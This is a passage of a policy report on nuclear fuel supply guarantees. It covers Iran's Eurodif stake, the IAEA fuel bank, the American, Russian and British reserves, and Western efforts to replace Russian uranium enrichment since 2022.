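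The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion. By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and also wanted the uranium. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any. Iran remained a shareholder, but according to a French-language account posted by Akhbarboom, the 1991 agreements gave it no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif kept a role on Eurodif's supervisory board and a share of its dividends.

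Iran earned a financial return on its investment but never received any fuel. It has since used the episode to argue that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it needs its own fuel cycle. The history only partly supports this, because Iran cancelled first and had no working power reactor for the uranium when France refused. But any country considering a similar share would notice that the plant, the technology and the courts were all in France.

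### The dispute over rights

Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries have a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". The IAEA experts concluded that a country may run every stage of fuel production itself if it honours its promise not to acquire weapons.

Many importing countries, including members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, therefore objected to guarantees that required them to give up enrichment. The treaty already treats five nuclear-armed states differently from everyone else, and a guarantee with this condition would also divide the remaining countries into those that may enrich and sell uranium and those that may only buy it. Importers saw no reason to make another concession, because they felt that suppliers had already restricted nuclear exports more than the treaty intended and that the nuclear-armed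 states had done too little to disarm.

Supporters could answer that no country had to accept the offer. In the experts' version, a country would give up enrichment at least for as long as its supply contract lasted, and could presumably reconsider afterward. Concern about new enrichment plants also extended beyond supplier countries. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, notes that states without nuclear weapons shared it, including some that wanted to abolish those weapons.

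The objection still had force. The experts reported that France and the United States wanted to remain self-sufficient in enrichment, even though the market had ample capacity. An importer could fairly ask why it should rely on a promise of supply when the countries making it would not rely on one themselves. The experts also conceded that a binding ban on national plants would change the treaty's bargain. States without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a ban only if it applied to every country and came with further steps towards disarmament.

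When NTI offered money for the IAEA bank in 2006, Holgate promised that the reserve would limit nobody's rights. The wording adopted in 2010 is consistent with that promise because it does not require countries to renounce enrichment to use the bank. According to Rauf, the Board and the member states emphasised that the bank would supplement the rights in Article IV.

This answered the objection, but it also dropped the exchange at the centre of the 1980s negotiations. The guarantee is more attractive without that condition, but a state can now accept it and still build an enrichment plant.

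### Did an assurance ever stop a country from enriching?

The IAEA experts listed 13 countries with enrichment plants in 2005. Rauf describes the same 13 in 2015, counting Urenco's three European hosts separately. Neither list includes North Korea. Thirty countries had nuclear power in 2015, so 17 of them ran reactors without an enrichment plant at home. The bank in Kazakhstan held no uranium yet, and the reserves in supplier states had opened only in 2010 and 2011, so most importers evidently didn't need a guarantee to keep importing.

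Shared ownership may have had more effect. Belgium, Italy and Spain owned parts of Eurodif, and none is among the 13. But Italy already had more enriched uranium than it needed, so it had reason enough not to build a plant. And Urenco's three founding countries all ended up with enrichment at home.

The United Arab Emirates made the clearest formal commitment not to enrich uranium, in an agreement with the United States that predates the IAEA bank. Brazil, Iran and South Korea are harder tests of fuel guarantees, because each has wanted enrichment partly for reasons other than reactor fuel.

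#### Brazil

Brazil had grounds to worry about its fuel supply, because in 1974 the United States withdrew its firm commitment to enrich fuel for reactors Brazil was planning. But the Brazilian navy developed the country's centrifuges, and it wanted a nuclear-powered submarine. A civilian fuel guarantee might have reduced that worry without changing the navy's plans. No such guarantee was available when Brazil began work on enrichment, and Brazil has kept its enrichment plant since the IAEA bank opened.

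#### Iran

In 2005 and 2006 Russia offered Iran a share in a joint enrichment plant on Russian soil. Iran would have kept some other stages of fuel production but given up enrichment. Its response was mixed, and Arms Control Today suggests that the Eurodif experience may have contributed to its reluctance. In October 2006 an Iranian official proposed a French-led consortium that would enrich uranium in Iran instead. The proposal surprised French officials, who said no such project was under negotiation, according to Bellona (2006).

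A similar disagreement arose in 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed a consortium with other countries in the region. The United States wanted to end enrichment in Iran, while Iran wanted any shared plant on its own territory. A compromise is difficult because the location largely determines who controls the plant. Iran could again own a share of a plant abroad and receive no fuel, but if the plant were in Iran, it could expel the foreign staff and keep the centrifuges.

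Fear of a cut-off explains only part of Iran's programme. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, yet Iran continued to enrich uranium, including to 60 percent, far beyond what power reactors need. A promise of reactor fuel would not replace that material, whether Iran wants it for leverage in negotiations or to be able to build a weapon quickly.

After war broke out on 28 February 2026, the bargaining was mainly about the existing stockpile and whether Iran could enrich at all. Sources told The National that Iran had offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent and send it to a third party (*Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*, 2026). But Iran's security chief has said the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

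In November, the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent on its own territory. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relays the claim and notes that in April the White House had called its opposition to Iranian enrichment a "red line". If the report is accurate, Iran would keep its own enrichment program after twenty years of proposals to replace it with a foreign or shared supply.

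#### South Korea

South Korea is closer to the kind of customer the guarantees were meant for. It has more than two dozen power reactors but no enrichment plant, so it imports its enriched uranium. It also needs American consent to enrich any uranium covered by its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement.

The United States used to oppose enrichment in South Korea. After President Trump met President Lee Jae Myung on 29 October 2025, the White House said it supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing there. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, call this a notable departure and contrast it with the demand for zero enrichment in Iran. The contrast also gives importers new grounds to complain of discrimination, because both countries are parties to the Non-Proliferation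 Treaty.

Formal talks on carrying out the October agreements began in June 2026, as Park reports in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (2026). The IAEA bank had been full for more than six years, but South Korea still wanted the freedom to enrich. The American veto therefore explains South Korea's earlier restraint better than any assurance of fuel does. The bank was also too small to make much difference to a country with so many reactors.

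A larger reserve would ease fears about supply, but South Korea has other motives for enriching uranium. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite*, reports that Seoul wants the same right to enrich as Saudi Arabia. Another motive may be military, since South Korea plans to launch a nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s and its talks with Washington cover submarines as well as enrichment. If Seoul wanted its own plant partly for submarine fuel, the IAEA bank would be no substitute, because the bank's model agreement forbids military use.

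Seoul is also bargaining over trade and investment. A South Korean vice foreign minister called investment issues "closely linked to security matters" (The Korea Times, *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement*, 2026). South Korea has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. American officials also want Korean companies to help build reactors, and one described their participation as almost mandatory (Park, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, 2026). This gives Seoul some leverage to ask for enrichment rights, whether or not it fears for its fuel supply.

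The two governments had planned a second round of talks on the 123 agreement for July but had still not set a date by 1 October. Later that month, an American official in Seoul said there was room to cooperate on enrichment but still "a lot of issues" to resolve, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. The official added that the United States had invested around $3 billion in its own enrichment capacity, partly to supply reactors in export markets. That could give South Korea another foreign source of fuel, but it is still seeking more freedom to enrich uranium itself.

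## Fuel reserves held by supplier states

The United States, Russia and Britain, which all sell enriched uranium, offer their own fuel guarantees. The United States and Russia have each set aside uranium for customers that lose their normal supply. Britain promises not to interrupt enrichment contracts for political reasons, but holds no uranium in reserve for such customers. All three governments worked out their offers between 2005 and 2011, years before the IAEA bank opened.

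### The American Assured Fuel Supply

In 2005 Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman announced that the United States would turn 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons, into a reserve of reactor fuel. The method, called down-blending, is to mix it with uranium that contains much less uranium-235, in this case until uranium-235 makes up about 4.95 percent of the mixture.

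According to the US Department of Energy's founding notice in the Federal Register (2011), the work began in 2007 and would yield about 290 tonnes of LEU by 2012. The department planned to use some of this to pay for the processing and keep about 230 tonnes as the reserve, which would be two and a half times the size of the IAEA bank. It estimated that the reserve would provide about six reloads for an average 1,000-megawatt reactor, assuming somewhat larger reloads than the estimates for the IAEA bank do.

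Bodman intended the uranium for foreign countries with good non-proliferation records, but they had no way to apply for it for six years, until the government published a procedure in August 2011 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States announces details of the American Assured Fuel Supply*, 2011). By then Congress had widened the reserve's purpose. When it approved the American contribution to the IAEA bank, it recommended that American companies also be able to buy the uranium Bodman had set aside, reasoning that the new bank would free it up.

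Only an American person or company can buy from the reserve directly, so a foreign reactor operator has to go through its American supplier. The applicant must show that the normal market cannot make up for a supply disruption, and that any foreign user has "good nonproliferation credentials", a phrase the founding notice does not define. The department's later guidance for applicants, in the Federal Register (2013), includes a question about whether the country has outstanding issues with the IAEA over its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Neither document requires the country to give up enrichment.

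The department sets the price when it delivers the uranium, using commercial market indices where it can. The buyer may pay less than under the IAEA's rule, which requires buyers to cover the full cost of restocking. But under the 2011 procedure, the proceeds go to the US Treasury, so they would not automatically fund a refill.

The buyer collects the uranium from Westinghouse's site in Columbia, South Carolina, and is responsible for transport and insurance. Westinghouse also makes fuel assemblies there, which could make it much easier to turn the stored uranium into fuel for a reactor that uses them, though the department guarantees only the uranium.

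A foreign sale needs several approvals. A committee of Energy Department officials reviews the request and advises the Energy Secretary, who decides. The State Department must agree, and the Energy Department must consult the Commerce and Defense departments. The American supplier also needs an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For some sales, the Secretary must determine that the transfer would not seriously harm American uranium mining, conversion or enrichment companies. The department promises an answer within "a reasonable time period" but sets no fixed deadline.

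### Domestic and foreign claims

The US Department of Energy did not set a fixed order of priority between American and foreign buyers, and it reserved the right to prioritise requests. In a general shortage, the Energy Secretary would therefore have to decide whether to send fuel abroad while American power companies were also requesting it.

The United States is itself a large importer. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a study by Congress's audit agency, puts the needs of the country's 96 large reactors at about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year. At that rate, the reserve's 230 tonnes would last six weeks. Imports met about 81 percent of American demand in 2024, and Russia supplied about 20 percent. The reserve could replace the Russian share for about seven months, with nothing left for foreign customers.

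Congress has since tied the reserve more closely to American industry. In the Nuclear Fuel Security Act of 2023, Congress told the Energy Secretary to expand the reserve and merge it with the Uranium Reserve, a separate government stockpile. New uranium must come from the United States, or from allies and partners if domestic supply is not practicable. Foreign recipients remain eligible, and the law does not rank them below American ones.

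Industry had wanted the merger for its own reasons. In comments published with the Department of Energy's *Strategy to Restore American Nuclear Energy Leadership*, Daniel Poneman, then head of the American enrichment company Centrus, supported it as a way to regain the country's "lost self-sufficiency". In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also had American reactors in mind when he called for a larger strategic uranium reserve as a buffer against Russian supplies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Looks to Boost Uranium Reserves for Nuclear Power* (2025). A foreign government could reasonably conclude that it would no longer have priority access to a reserve that Bodman had created for countries like it.

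### How much uranium the American reserve still holds

The reserve's present size is unclear. The 230 tonnes is a planning figure from 2011, and the department has not updated it in its later notices. Those notices also report no sale or transfer, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, because they deal with paperwork rather than stocks.

The programme still exists. In *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2024), the National Nuclear Security Administration, the branch of the Energy Department that runs the reserve, proposed keeping the programme's application form for another three years. The agency estimated ten responses a year to calculate paperwork costs; the estimate does not show that anyone had applied. *The American Assured Fuel Supply Program*, an entry in an online list of government forms, gives the form's current expiry date as 31 August 2027.

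The wording of the law doesn't make clear whether any uranium had left the reserve. Congress told the Secretary to "refill and expand" the reserve, which might suggest that some had, but the law also allows the Secretary to "maintain" the stock.

The reserve's uranium could also be useful for American weapons programmes. Two power reactors make tritium for nuclear weapons, and they need LEU free of foreign restrictions on military use. According to GAO, the United States lost its last plant able to enrich such uranium in 2013 and now gets it by down-blending old weapons material. The fuel reserve was also made this way, so it might be suitable. GAO found that the existing military inventory should last until the early 2040s, which makes an early transfer to military use less likely. After that, a foreign customer's claim on the reserve could compete with a military one.

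### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia keeps about 120 tonnes of LEU at Angarsk, a city in eastern Siberia that also has an enrichment plant. By the measure used for the IAEA bank, this is enough for about four reactor reloads. The IAEA's Board approved the arrangement in November 2009, and the agency signed an agreement with Rosatom in March 2010. Russia filled the reserve by the end of that year and pays to store it.

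Under this agreement, a country that loses its supply applies to the IAEA instead of to Russia. The disruption must not have a technical or commercial cause, the test that Goldschmidt doubted the Director General could apply. If the Director General approves the request, Rosatom must take the uranium to St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and then to the customer's country. The IAEA pays Russia a market-based price and recovers it from the customer.

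Russia agreed in advance to issue the export permits. On paper, therefore, it has no say in which country gets the uranium. In practice it could stop a delivery at several points:

- The guards and plant staff at Angarsk could refuse to release the cylinders. IAEA inspectors can check that the uranium is there, but they cannot move it.
- The railway journey to St Petersburg is more than 5,000 kilometres, all of it inside Russia.
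- Officials could delay the export permits despite the promise to issue them.
- The port could refuse to load the ship.

The IAEA does not own the uranium at Angarsk until the cylinders reach the port, whereas it already owns the uranium stored in Kazakhstan. If Russia withheld the cylinders, the agency could complain that Russia had broken the agreement, but it would have no property to recover. Withholding them would also hurt Rosatom, which sells reactors abroad, because its customers would see that a Russian fuel guarantee had failed. This risk is a real deterrent, but a weaker one if Russia has already cut off the customer and accepted some of the damage to its reputation.

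Neither side is known to have cancelled the agreement since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and no country is known to have used the reserve. But the reserve has become harder to rely on. Russia restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States in November 2024, which showed that it would use export permits in a political dispute. The United States had banned imports of Russian LEU that August, with waivers possible until the end of 2027. A foreign customer whose fuel assemblies are made in the United States might therefore be unable to send Angarsk uranium there.

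The IAEA bank's tested route also runs through Russia, so Russia could block shipments from both reserves to a country that was counting on them.

### The British assurance

Britain first proposed its guarantee in 2007 as an "enrichment bond". The IAEA's Board approved a version called the Nuclear Fuel Assurance in March 2011. It is a model agreement for a supplier government, a customer's government and the IAEA to sign. The supplier government promises not to interrupt the customer's enrichment contracts for political reasons, as long as the customer keeps its non-proliferation commitments. The IAEA judges whether the customer has kept them.

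British ministers would promise in advance to let the enrichment company keep delivering even if Britain had, for example, a trade dispute with the customer. The customer would not have to find a new supplier or wait for uranium from a distant warehouse. Unlike a stock of 90 or even 230 tonnes, the promise can cover a contract of any size, so it could be as useful to a country with twenty reactors as to a country with one.

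The assurance covers only deliberate political interference. It does not cover plant breakdowns or commercial disputes between the customer and the company. If Britain broke its promise, the customer would have a legal grievance, but the assurance would not supply replacement fuel.

Urenco's shared control further weakens the British promise, because Britain's signature would not bind Germany or the Netherlands. Both would also have to sign before a customer could treat the promise as covering the whole company. No country is known to have signed an agreement with Britain on this model.

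### Who can refuse

The party that makes the formal decision often does not have physical control. The last column of this table therefore includes governments that have no right to refuse but could still prevent delivery.

| Scheme | Custody | Trigger | Eligibility condition | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, 90 tonnes | IAEA owns the uranium; Kazakhstan guards it | Exceptional disruption, with no LEU available from the market or other governments | Comprehensive safeguards agreement; no open safeguards issue before the Board | The Director General; in practice also Kazakhstan and the transit country |
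| American Assured Fuel Supply, about 230 tonnes planned | The US government owns the uranium; Westinghouse stores it | Disruption that the normal market cannot resolve | "Good nonproliferation credentials" for a foreign user | The Energy Secretary, the State Department and the NRC |
| Angarsk reserve, about 120 tonnes | Russia, until delivery at St Petersburg | Disruption with no technical or commercial cause | Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities | The Director General; in practice also Russia |
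| British assurance, no stock | None; the enrichment company delivers under its contract | Political interference with an enrichment contract | A signed agreement and continued compliance with non-proliferation commitments | The IAEA, on compliance; in practice also Britain |

The American scheme gives the supplier state the most discretion. Russia and Britain have handed the IAEA part of the decision, while the United States decides each case under its own law. An American refusal would break no agreement with the IAEA, so the consequences would be milder for the United States than a similar refusal would be for Russia. But the United States has also promised less, and a customer can see in advance which officials it would have to persuade.

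### Why a supplier state might still be a good place for a reserve

A reserve is least useful when the government that caused the emergency also controls the stock. A country that fears an American embargo gains little from a uranium reserve in South Carolina, however large, because the officials who blocked its regular fuel could also refuse the export licence.

Reserves held by supplier states have considerable practical advantages. The United States already owned the weapons uranium and could cover the cost of processing by giving up about a fifth of the resulting LEU, whereas the IAEA had to find donors first. Russia filled its reserve about a year after the Board approved it, while the IAEA bank took nine years from approval to the final delivery. Russia could probably also replace uranium quickly, since GAO cites an estimate that one Russian company has 40 percent of the world's enrichment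 capacity. But supplier states can also be slow. In the United States, six years passed between Bodman's announcement and the first application procedure.

Supplier reserves are also more useful together than separately, because a customer cut off by one government may be able to turn to another. Suppose a country thinks a cut-off is equally likely to come from the United States or Russia. It expects each government's reserve to work 90 percent of the time if the other government caused the emergency, but only 10 percent of the time if the same government did. If the country has access to only one reserve, that reserve would work half the time. If it has access to both, and the two governments decide independently, at least one would work 91 percent of the time.

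These numbers are invented, but the difference between one reserve and two could change a decision to build. In the earlier model, a scare that doubled the yearly risk of a cut-off raised the required reliability to 70 percent. Two reserves would meet that requirement, but one would not. If the country feared a cut-off only by Moscow, the American reserve alone would work nine times in ten, and Angarsk would add just one percentage point.

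The calculation also holds only if the United States and Russia do not refuse the same customer. They sometimes agree, as in June 2010, when both voted for United Nations sanctions on Iran. A country in that position could not count on either reserve. The IAEA bank would not have helped Iran either, because the agency's Board already had an open safeguards case on it.

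## Replacing Russian uranium enrichment after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many Western buyers of Russian reactor fuel began looking for other suppliers, although Russia had not cut them off. Some worried that it might, and the US government also wanted to reduce Russia's income for the war, according to Reuters' *US ban on Russian-enriched uranium imports begins Aug. 11, Energy Department says*. Governments had designed their fuel reserves for the opposite case, in which a supplier cuts off a willing buyer.

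### Why buyers had relied on Russia

Russia has roughly 40 percent of world enrichment capacity. Its share is more than 27 million separative work units a year, according to S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026).

A separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of enrichment, not the weight of the uranium. The effort depends on how much uranium-235 is in the feed, the product and the waste. EIA's *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), from the American government's energy statistics agency, gives the formula:

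SWU = *P*·V(*x*p) + *W*·V(*x*w) − *F*·V(*x*f), where V(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) ln((1 − *x*)/*x*)

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. A plant needs 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium and 6.9 SWU to make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5 percent if it leaves 0.25 percent in the waste. At that rate, a 30-tonne reload for a large reactor takes about 206,000 SWU, which would cost $22 million at the average American price in 2025.

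A plant short of centrifuges can also produce more enriched uranium with the ones it has by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. At 0.3 percent, the same kilogram of enriched uranium takes 9 percent fewer SWU but 11 percent more natural uranium.

American power companies bought 28 percent of their enrichment from Russia in 2021. In the EU, Russia's share was still 23.6 percent in 2024, after utilities had begun to diversify.

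The main attraction of Russian enrichment was its price. The average price American utilities paid for enrichment fell from $142 per SWU in 2013 to just under $100 in 2020, so Western companies had little reason to build new plants. Stanislav Mitrakhovich, an analyst at a Russian government university quoted by S&P Global, says Europe trapped itself by reducing its own capacity while relying on cheaper Russian supplies. His account suits Moscow, but Urenco's chief executive also describes large Russian over-capacity.

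### New contracts and larger stocks

Utilities buy enrichment years ahead, so they could start to move away from Russian suppliers before their governments required it. Ukraine's state nuclear company, Energoatom, signed a contract with Urenco in November 2023 that runs until 2035 and can be extended to 2043. The Canadian company Cameco provides the natural uranium.

Such contracts added to Urenco's order book, which the company reported at €21.3 billion at the end of 2025, with deliveries into the 2040s. It rose by another €6 billion in the first half of 2026. The growth comes partly from fear of Russia, but also from existing reactors staying open longer and data centres needing more electricity.

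Utilities also kept more uranium of their own. American reactor owners had 20 percent more enriched uranium hexafluoride at the end of 2025 than four years earlier, according to the EIA. Their total stock was slightly more than they load into reactors in a year, though some of it was already at fuel factories and not available as a reserve. EU utilities also bought more material in 2025 than they loaded.

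### The American ban and Russia's response

The American ban on Russian LEU took effect in August 2024 and lasts until the end of 2040, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE unveils process for Russian LEU import waivers*. Until 1 January 2028, the Energy Department can waive the ban for an importer if a reactor or an American nuclear company has no other viable source, or if the import is in the national interest. The department's procedure required utilities to show that the alternatives were unreasonably priced, according to S&P Global (2024).

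The law also sets a yearly limit on these imports, which falls slightly from about 477 tonnes in 2024 to 459 tonnes in 2027 and then drops to zero (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Waiver Procedures for Uranium Imports from Russia*). Centrus received the first waiver in July 2024 for deliveries it had already contracted for (S&P Global's *DOE allows nuclear company Centrus to import Russian uranium in 2024-25* (2024)). Constellation, the largest American reactor operator, also received one.

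The waivers did not oblige Russia to deliver. In 2024 the Russian exporter Tenex declared force majeure, a legal claim that outside events excuse a party from its contract. The declaration gave American customers 60 days to obtain waivers, as The Deep Dive's *Retaliation To US Ban On Russian Uranium Seems To Have Begun* reports. Russia then imposed its own export restrictions that November, and S&P Global reported that uranium prices rose at the news. An exporter can still ship with a one-off licence from Russia's export-control agency, as Вологодская explains.

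Each delivery therefore needs permission from both governments, and both have continued to give it. American purchases of Russian enrichment were higher in 2025 than in 2024:

| Year | Russian enrichment bought by US utilities (million SWU) | Share of their purchases | Average price per SWU, all suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.95 | 28% | $99.54 |
| 2022 | 3.41 | 24% | $101.03 |
| 2023 | 4.14 | 27% | $106.97 |
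| 2024 | 3.04 | 20% | $97.66 |
| 2025 | 3.28 | 26% | $108.70 |

The share rose partly because utilities bought less enrichment altogether. It was still well above the 17 percent of a decade earlier, according to a Bloomberg comparison cited in nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026). The 3.28 million SWU would make about 480 tonnes of 4.5 percent uranium, close to the 2025 import limit of 470 tonnes. This estimate is rough, because utilities order different enrichment levels and may not import the uranium in the year they buy it, but it suggests that the waivers have so far preserved most of the trade.

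On 18 November 2026, Rosatom's chief executive, Alexey Likhachev, said deliveries to the United States were continuing under one-off clearances and that he expected the same in 2027 (TASS's *Rosatom continues nuclear product supplies to the US*). He also said the terms of cooperation needed to be "discussed and resolved" (Reuters' *Russia says US, despite current sanctions, will likely need more*). He spoke the day before a summit of the Russian, American and Chinese presidents, and had briefed Putin on the subject. Rosatom has an obvious interest in presenting itself as indispensable, but American purchases support that claim in the short term.

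### Europe's slower exit

The European Commission said in May 2025 that it would propose phasing out Russian nuclear fuel. *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments* (Abnett and Crellin, August 2026) reported that the Commission had still not done so. Officials expected opposition from Slovakia, Hungary and France, which are large buyers. France got 39 percent of its imported enriched uranium from Russia in 2025.

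Russia's share of EU enrichment fell slightly in 2025, to 22.6 percent, but the amount it supplied rose by 12 percent, to 2.7 million SWU. EU imports of Russian enriched uranium rose from €21 million in the first four months of 2025 to €164 million in the same months of 2026. Russian state media called this proof of dependence. Tim Yeo, who chairs a pro-nuclear organisation, pointed out that more than half of the 2026 total arrived in April, mostly in France, and that a single large consignment can distort the figures for a short period.

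Britain banned Russian uranium from 20 May 2026, except what existing nuclear plants need to keep operating, according to Interfax's *UK bans uranium imports from Russia with several exceptions* (2026). Bellona (2026) finds the exception strange because Britain has helped Ukraine do without Russian fuel while still permitting it at home.

### New fuel for Soviet-designed reactors

A utility that replaces Russian enrichment also needs fuel assemblies that fit its reactor. Most EU utilities could already choose between at least two suppliers, but owners of VVERs, the Soviet-designed reactors common in eastern Europe, depended on one design and one supplier. An EU policy document on EU Monitor describes this dependence as a vulnerability.

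The Czech utility ČEZ had started to address this before the invasion. It opened a fuel tender for its Temelín plant in 2018 and chose Westinghouse and the French company Framatome in June 2022, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Dependency is not just about gas and oil*. Westinghouse had fuelled the plant for its first decade before Russia's TVEL replaced it.

World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* reports that every EU operator of VVERs had a contract with a non-Russian fuel supplier by the end of 2025. Replacing the Russian fuel in the reactors will take longer. In June 2026 Slovakia began loading Russian fuel into a new reactor, Mochovce 4, while Westinghouse was still seeking a licence for its fuel at two older units there. Framatome was due to begin deliveries to Slovakia in 2027 and planned to supply the first test assemblies of its own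 design in 2028.

Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing Russian enrichment. Westinghouse makes fuel for Ukraine's nuclear plants from uranium enriched in the West, and Bellona judges that this has kept the plants independent of Russian fuel and raw materials for several years.

Reactors of this type also need other Russian parts. Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant ended a contract for Russian rupture disks, which relieve excess pressure, after the supplier asked for new terms. The plant fitted Bulgarian disks instead. Some failed, and it had to shut one reactor several times in 2026 to replace them.

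Russia can also use its role as a plant's original designer to discourage switching suppliers. In June 2026 Sergei Shoigu, the secretary of its Security Council, objected to Armenia's use of Western contractors at its nuclear plant and its talks about non-Russian fuel. He said Armenia might lose Rosatom's guarantee of the plant's safety and that this "could also lead to a disaster".

### What replacement costs and how long it takes

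Prices for enrichment and for conversion, the step that turns mined uranium into the gas for centrifuges, almost tripled between February 2022 and December 2023, according to the EU document. Yet American utilities paid only 9 percent more per SWU in 2025 than in 2021, not adjusted for inflation. They made all of their 2025 purchases under long-term contracts, many of which probably dated from before the price rise. They will pay more of the increase as they sign new contracts.

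Utilities can afford higher enrichment prices. The increase so far adds less than $2 million to the cost of a large reactor's reload. If the 2021 price tripled, a reload would cost $41 million more, or roughly half a cent for each kilowatt-hour the reactor generates in a year. Going without a reload would be far worse, because the reactor would have to shut down. Utilities therefore have reason to pay well above the Russian price for a supplier they trust, but replacing Russian enrichment still requires building centrifuges.

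Urenco's plant in Eunice, New Mexico, is the only commercial producer of LEU in the United States. It can produce 4.3 million SWU a year, about a third of American demand. Bellona reports that Urenco announced an extra 700,000 SWU in July 2023, started the first new centrifuges in May 2025, had the fifth group running by the end of June 2026, and expects to finish in 2027.

A larger expansion will take much longer. In June 2026 Urenco announced another 2.1 million SWU of capacity at Eunice, which requires a new plant. Construction is due to begin in 2029, and the first centrifuges should start in 2032 and the last in 2036. The two expansions together would produce less than the United States bought from Russia in 2025, and most of the new capacity would arrive years after the waivers end.

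Urenco plans to add 4.6 million SWU of annual capacity over the next decade across its American, Dutch and German sites. If demand did not grow, this would replace about three-quarters of the roughly 6 million SWU that the United States and the EU bought from Russia in 2025. Orano has also announced an expansion in France. The US government is funding projects by Centrus, Global Laser Enrichment, General Matter and an Orano subsidiary. The 2024 ban freed $2.7 billion for domestic nuclear fuel supply, and the government committed that much to enrichment in 2026.

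A ban also reassures investors in new plants. Urenco's chief executive, Boris Schucht, told Abnett and Crellin that uncertainty about EU policy was deterring investment in Europe. He fears that Russian uranium shut out of America will go to the EU and undercut a new plant there. The American ban offers more protection, but Urenco's second expansion at Eunice would be complete only four years before the ban expires. Likhachev's talk of renewed cooperation gives investors another reason to wonder whether the ban will last that long.

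### Fuel that almost nobody else made

High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. Many advanced reactor designs need it, as do some research reactors, including those that make medical isotopes. Making a kilogram at 19.75 percent takes about 41 SWU, six times as much as a kilogram of ordinary 4.5 percent fuel. A plant must be designed and licensed for HALEU to produce it.

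The EU relied on Russia and the United States for this material. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Russian supplies are likely to be unavailable for a long time and American supplies are uncertain. The Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees the EU's nuclear fuel supply, reports that a European project to prepare for producing the material recently finished. The EU still has to build the production capacity.

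Reactor developers struggle to attract customers and finance without an assured fuel supply, while enrichment companies hesitate to build plants for reactors that do not exist yet. The Atlantic Council's *How a HALEU bank could work* proposes a fuel bank to end this deadlock. The bank would promise to buy a certain amount of HALEU before reactor owners needed it, and would later sell it to them. Enrichment companies could use that promise to finance their plants, and developers could show investors where the fuel would come from.

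Unlike the IAEA bank, a HALEU bank would sell fuel routinely, because it would exist to create the market. If the reactors were late, as Italy's were when it owned part of Eurodif, the bank's sponsors would be left with expensive fuel and no customers.

The stock would also need tighter protection. By the SWU formula, uranium at 19.75 percent has had about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material, compared with six-tenths for uranium at 3.5 percent. A HALEU bank with loose custody rules would make proliferation easier, even if it led fewer countries to want their own enrichment plants.

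### Why the fuel reserves made little difference

The existing reserves were too small to supply buyers who all wanted to stop buying from Russia at once. Russia's 2025 deliveries to the United States and the EU were enough for almost 900 tonnes of LEU. The 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan and the roughly 230 tonnes planned for the American reserve could together have replaced those deliveries for four to five months. Both reserves would then have been empty, leaving nothing for a small country in an emergency. The third reserve, at Angarsk, belongs to Russia, so it was not an alternative to Russian supply.

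The rules were a bigger obstacle. Western buyers did not meet the IAEA bank's last-resort condition because they could still get LEU from Russia, even though they no longer wanted to buy it there. If a government chooses to ban a supplier and its utilities then run short, the IAEA probably would not count this as an exceptional disruption.

The waivers worked as a supply assurance for American utilities. They had a trigger (no viable alternative), a yearly limit on the total and, unlike the IAEA bank, a test for unreasonable prices. But the fuel came from Russia, so the waivers kept reactors running in the meantime but prolonged the dependence that Congress wanted to end.

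Ukraine seems closer to the customer that the sponsors of fuel reserves had in mind, but it had willing suppliers and needed help to pay them. Britain guaranteed loans for Energoatom's purchases from Urenco, starting with £192 million in 2023, under which Deutsche Bank and Barclays lent Energoatom £181 million. In June 2026 Britain offered guarantees for another £210 million to cover two more years, although investigators had uncovered a large corruption scheme at Energoatom the previous November. The IAEA bank would not have solved Ukraine's payment problem, because it requires payment before delivery.

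### Which duplication proved useful

Alternative fuel for Russian-designed VVER reactors was the most useful duplication. Without it, Ukraine would have had little use for enriched uranium from Urenco. A utility with no worries about Russia would have had little reason to pay for a second design, because Russian fuel already fitted these reactors. It helped that Westinghouse and its customers had started before the emergency. Operators that started later have contracts, but many are still waiting for the fuel.

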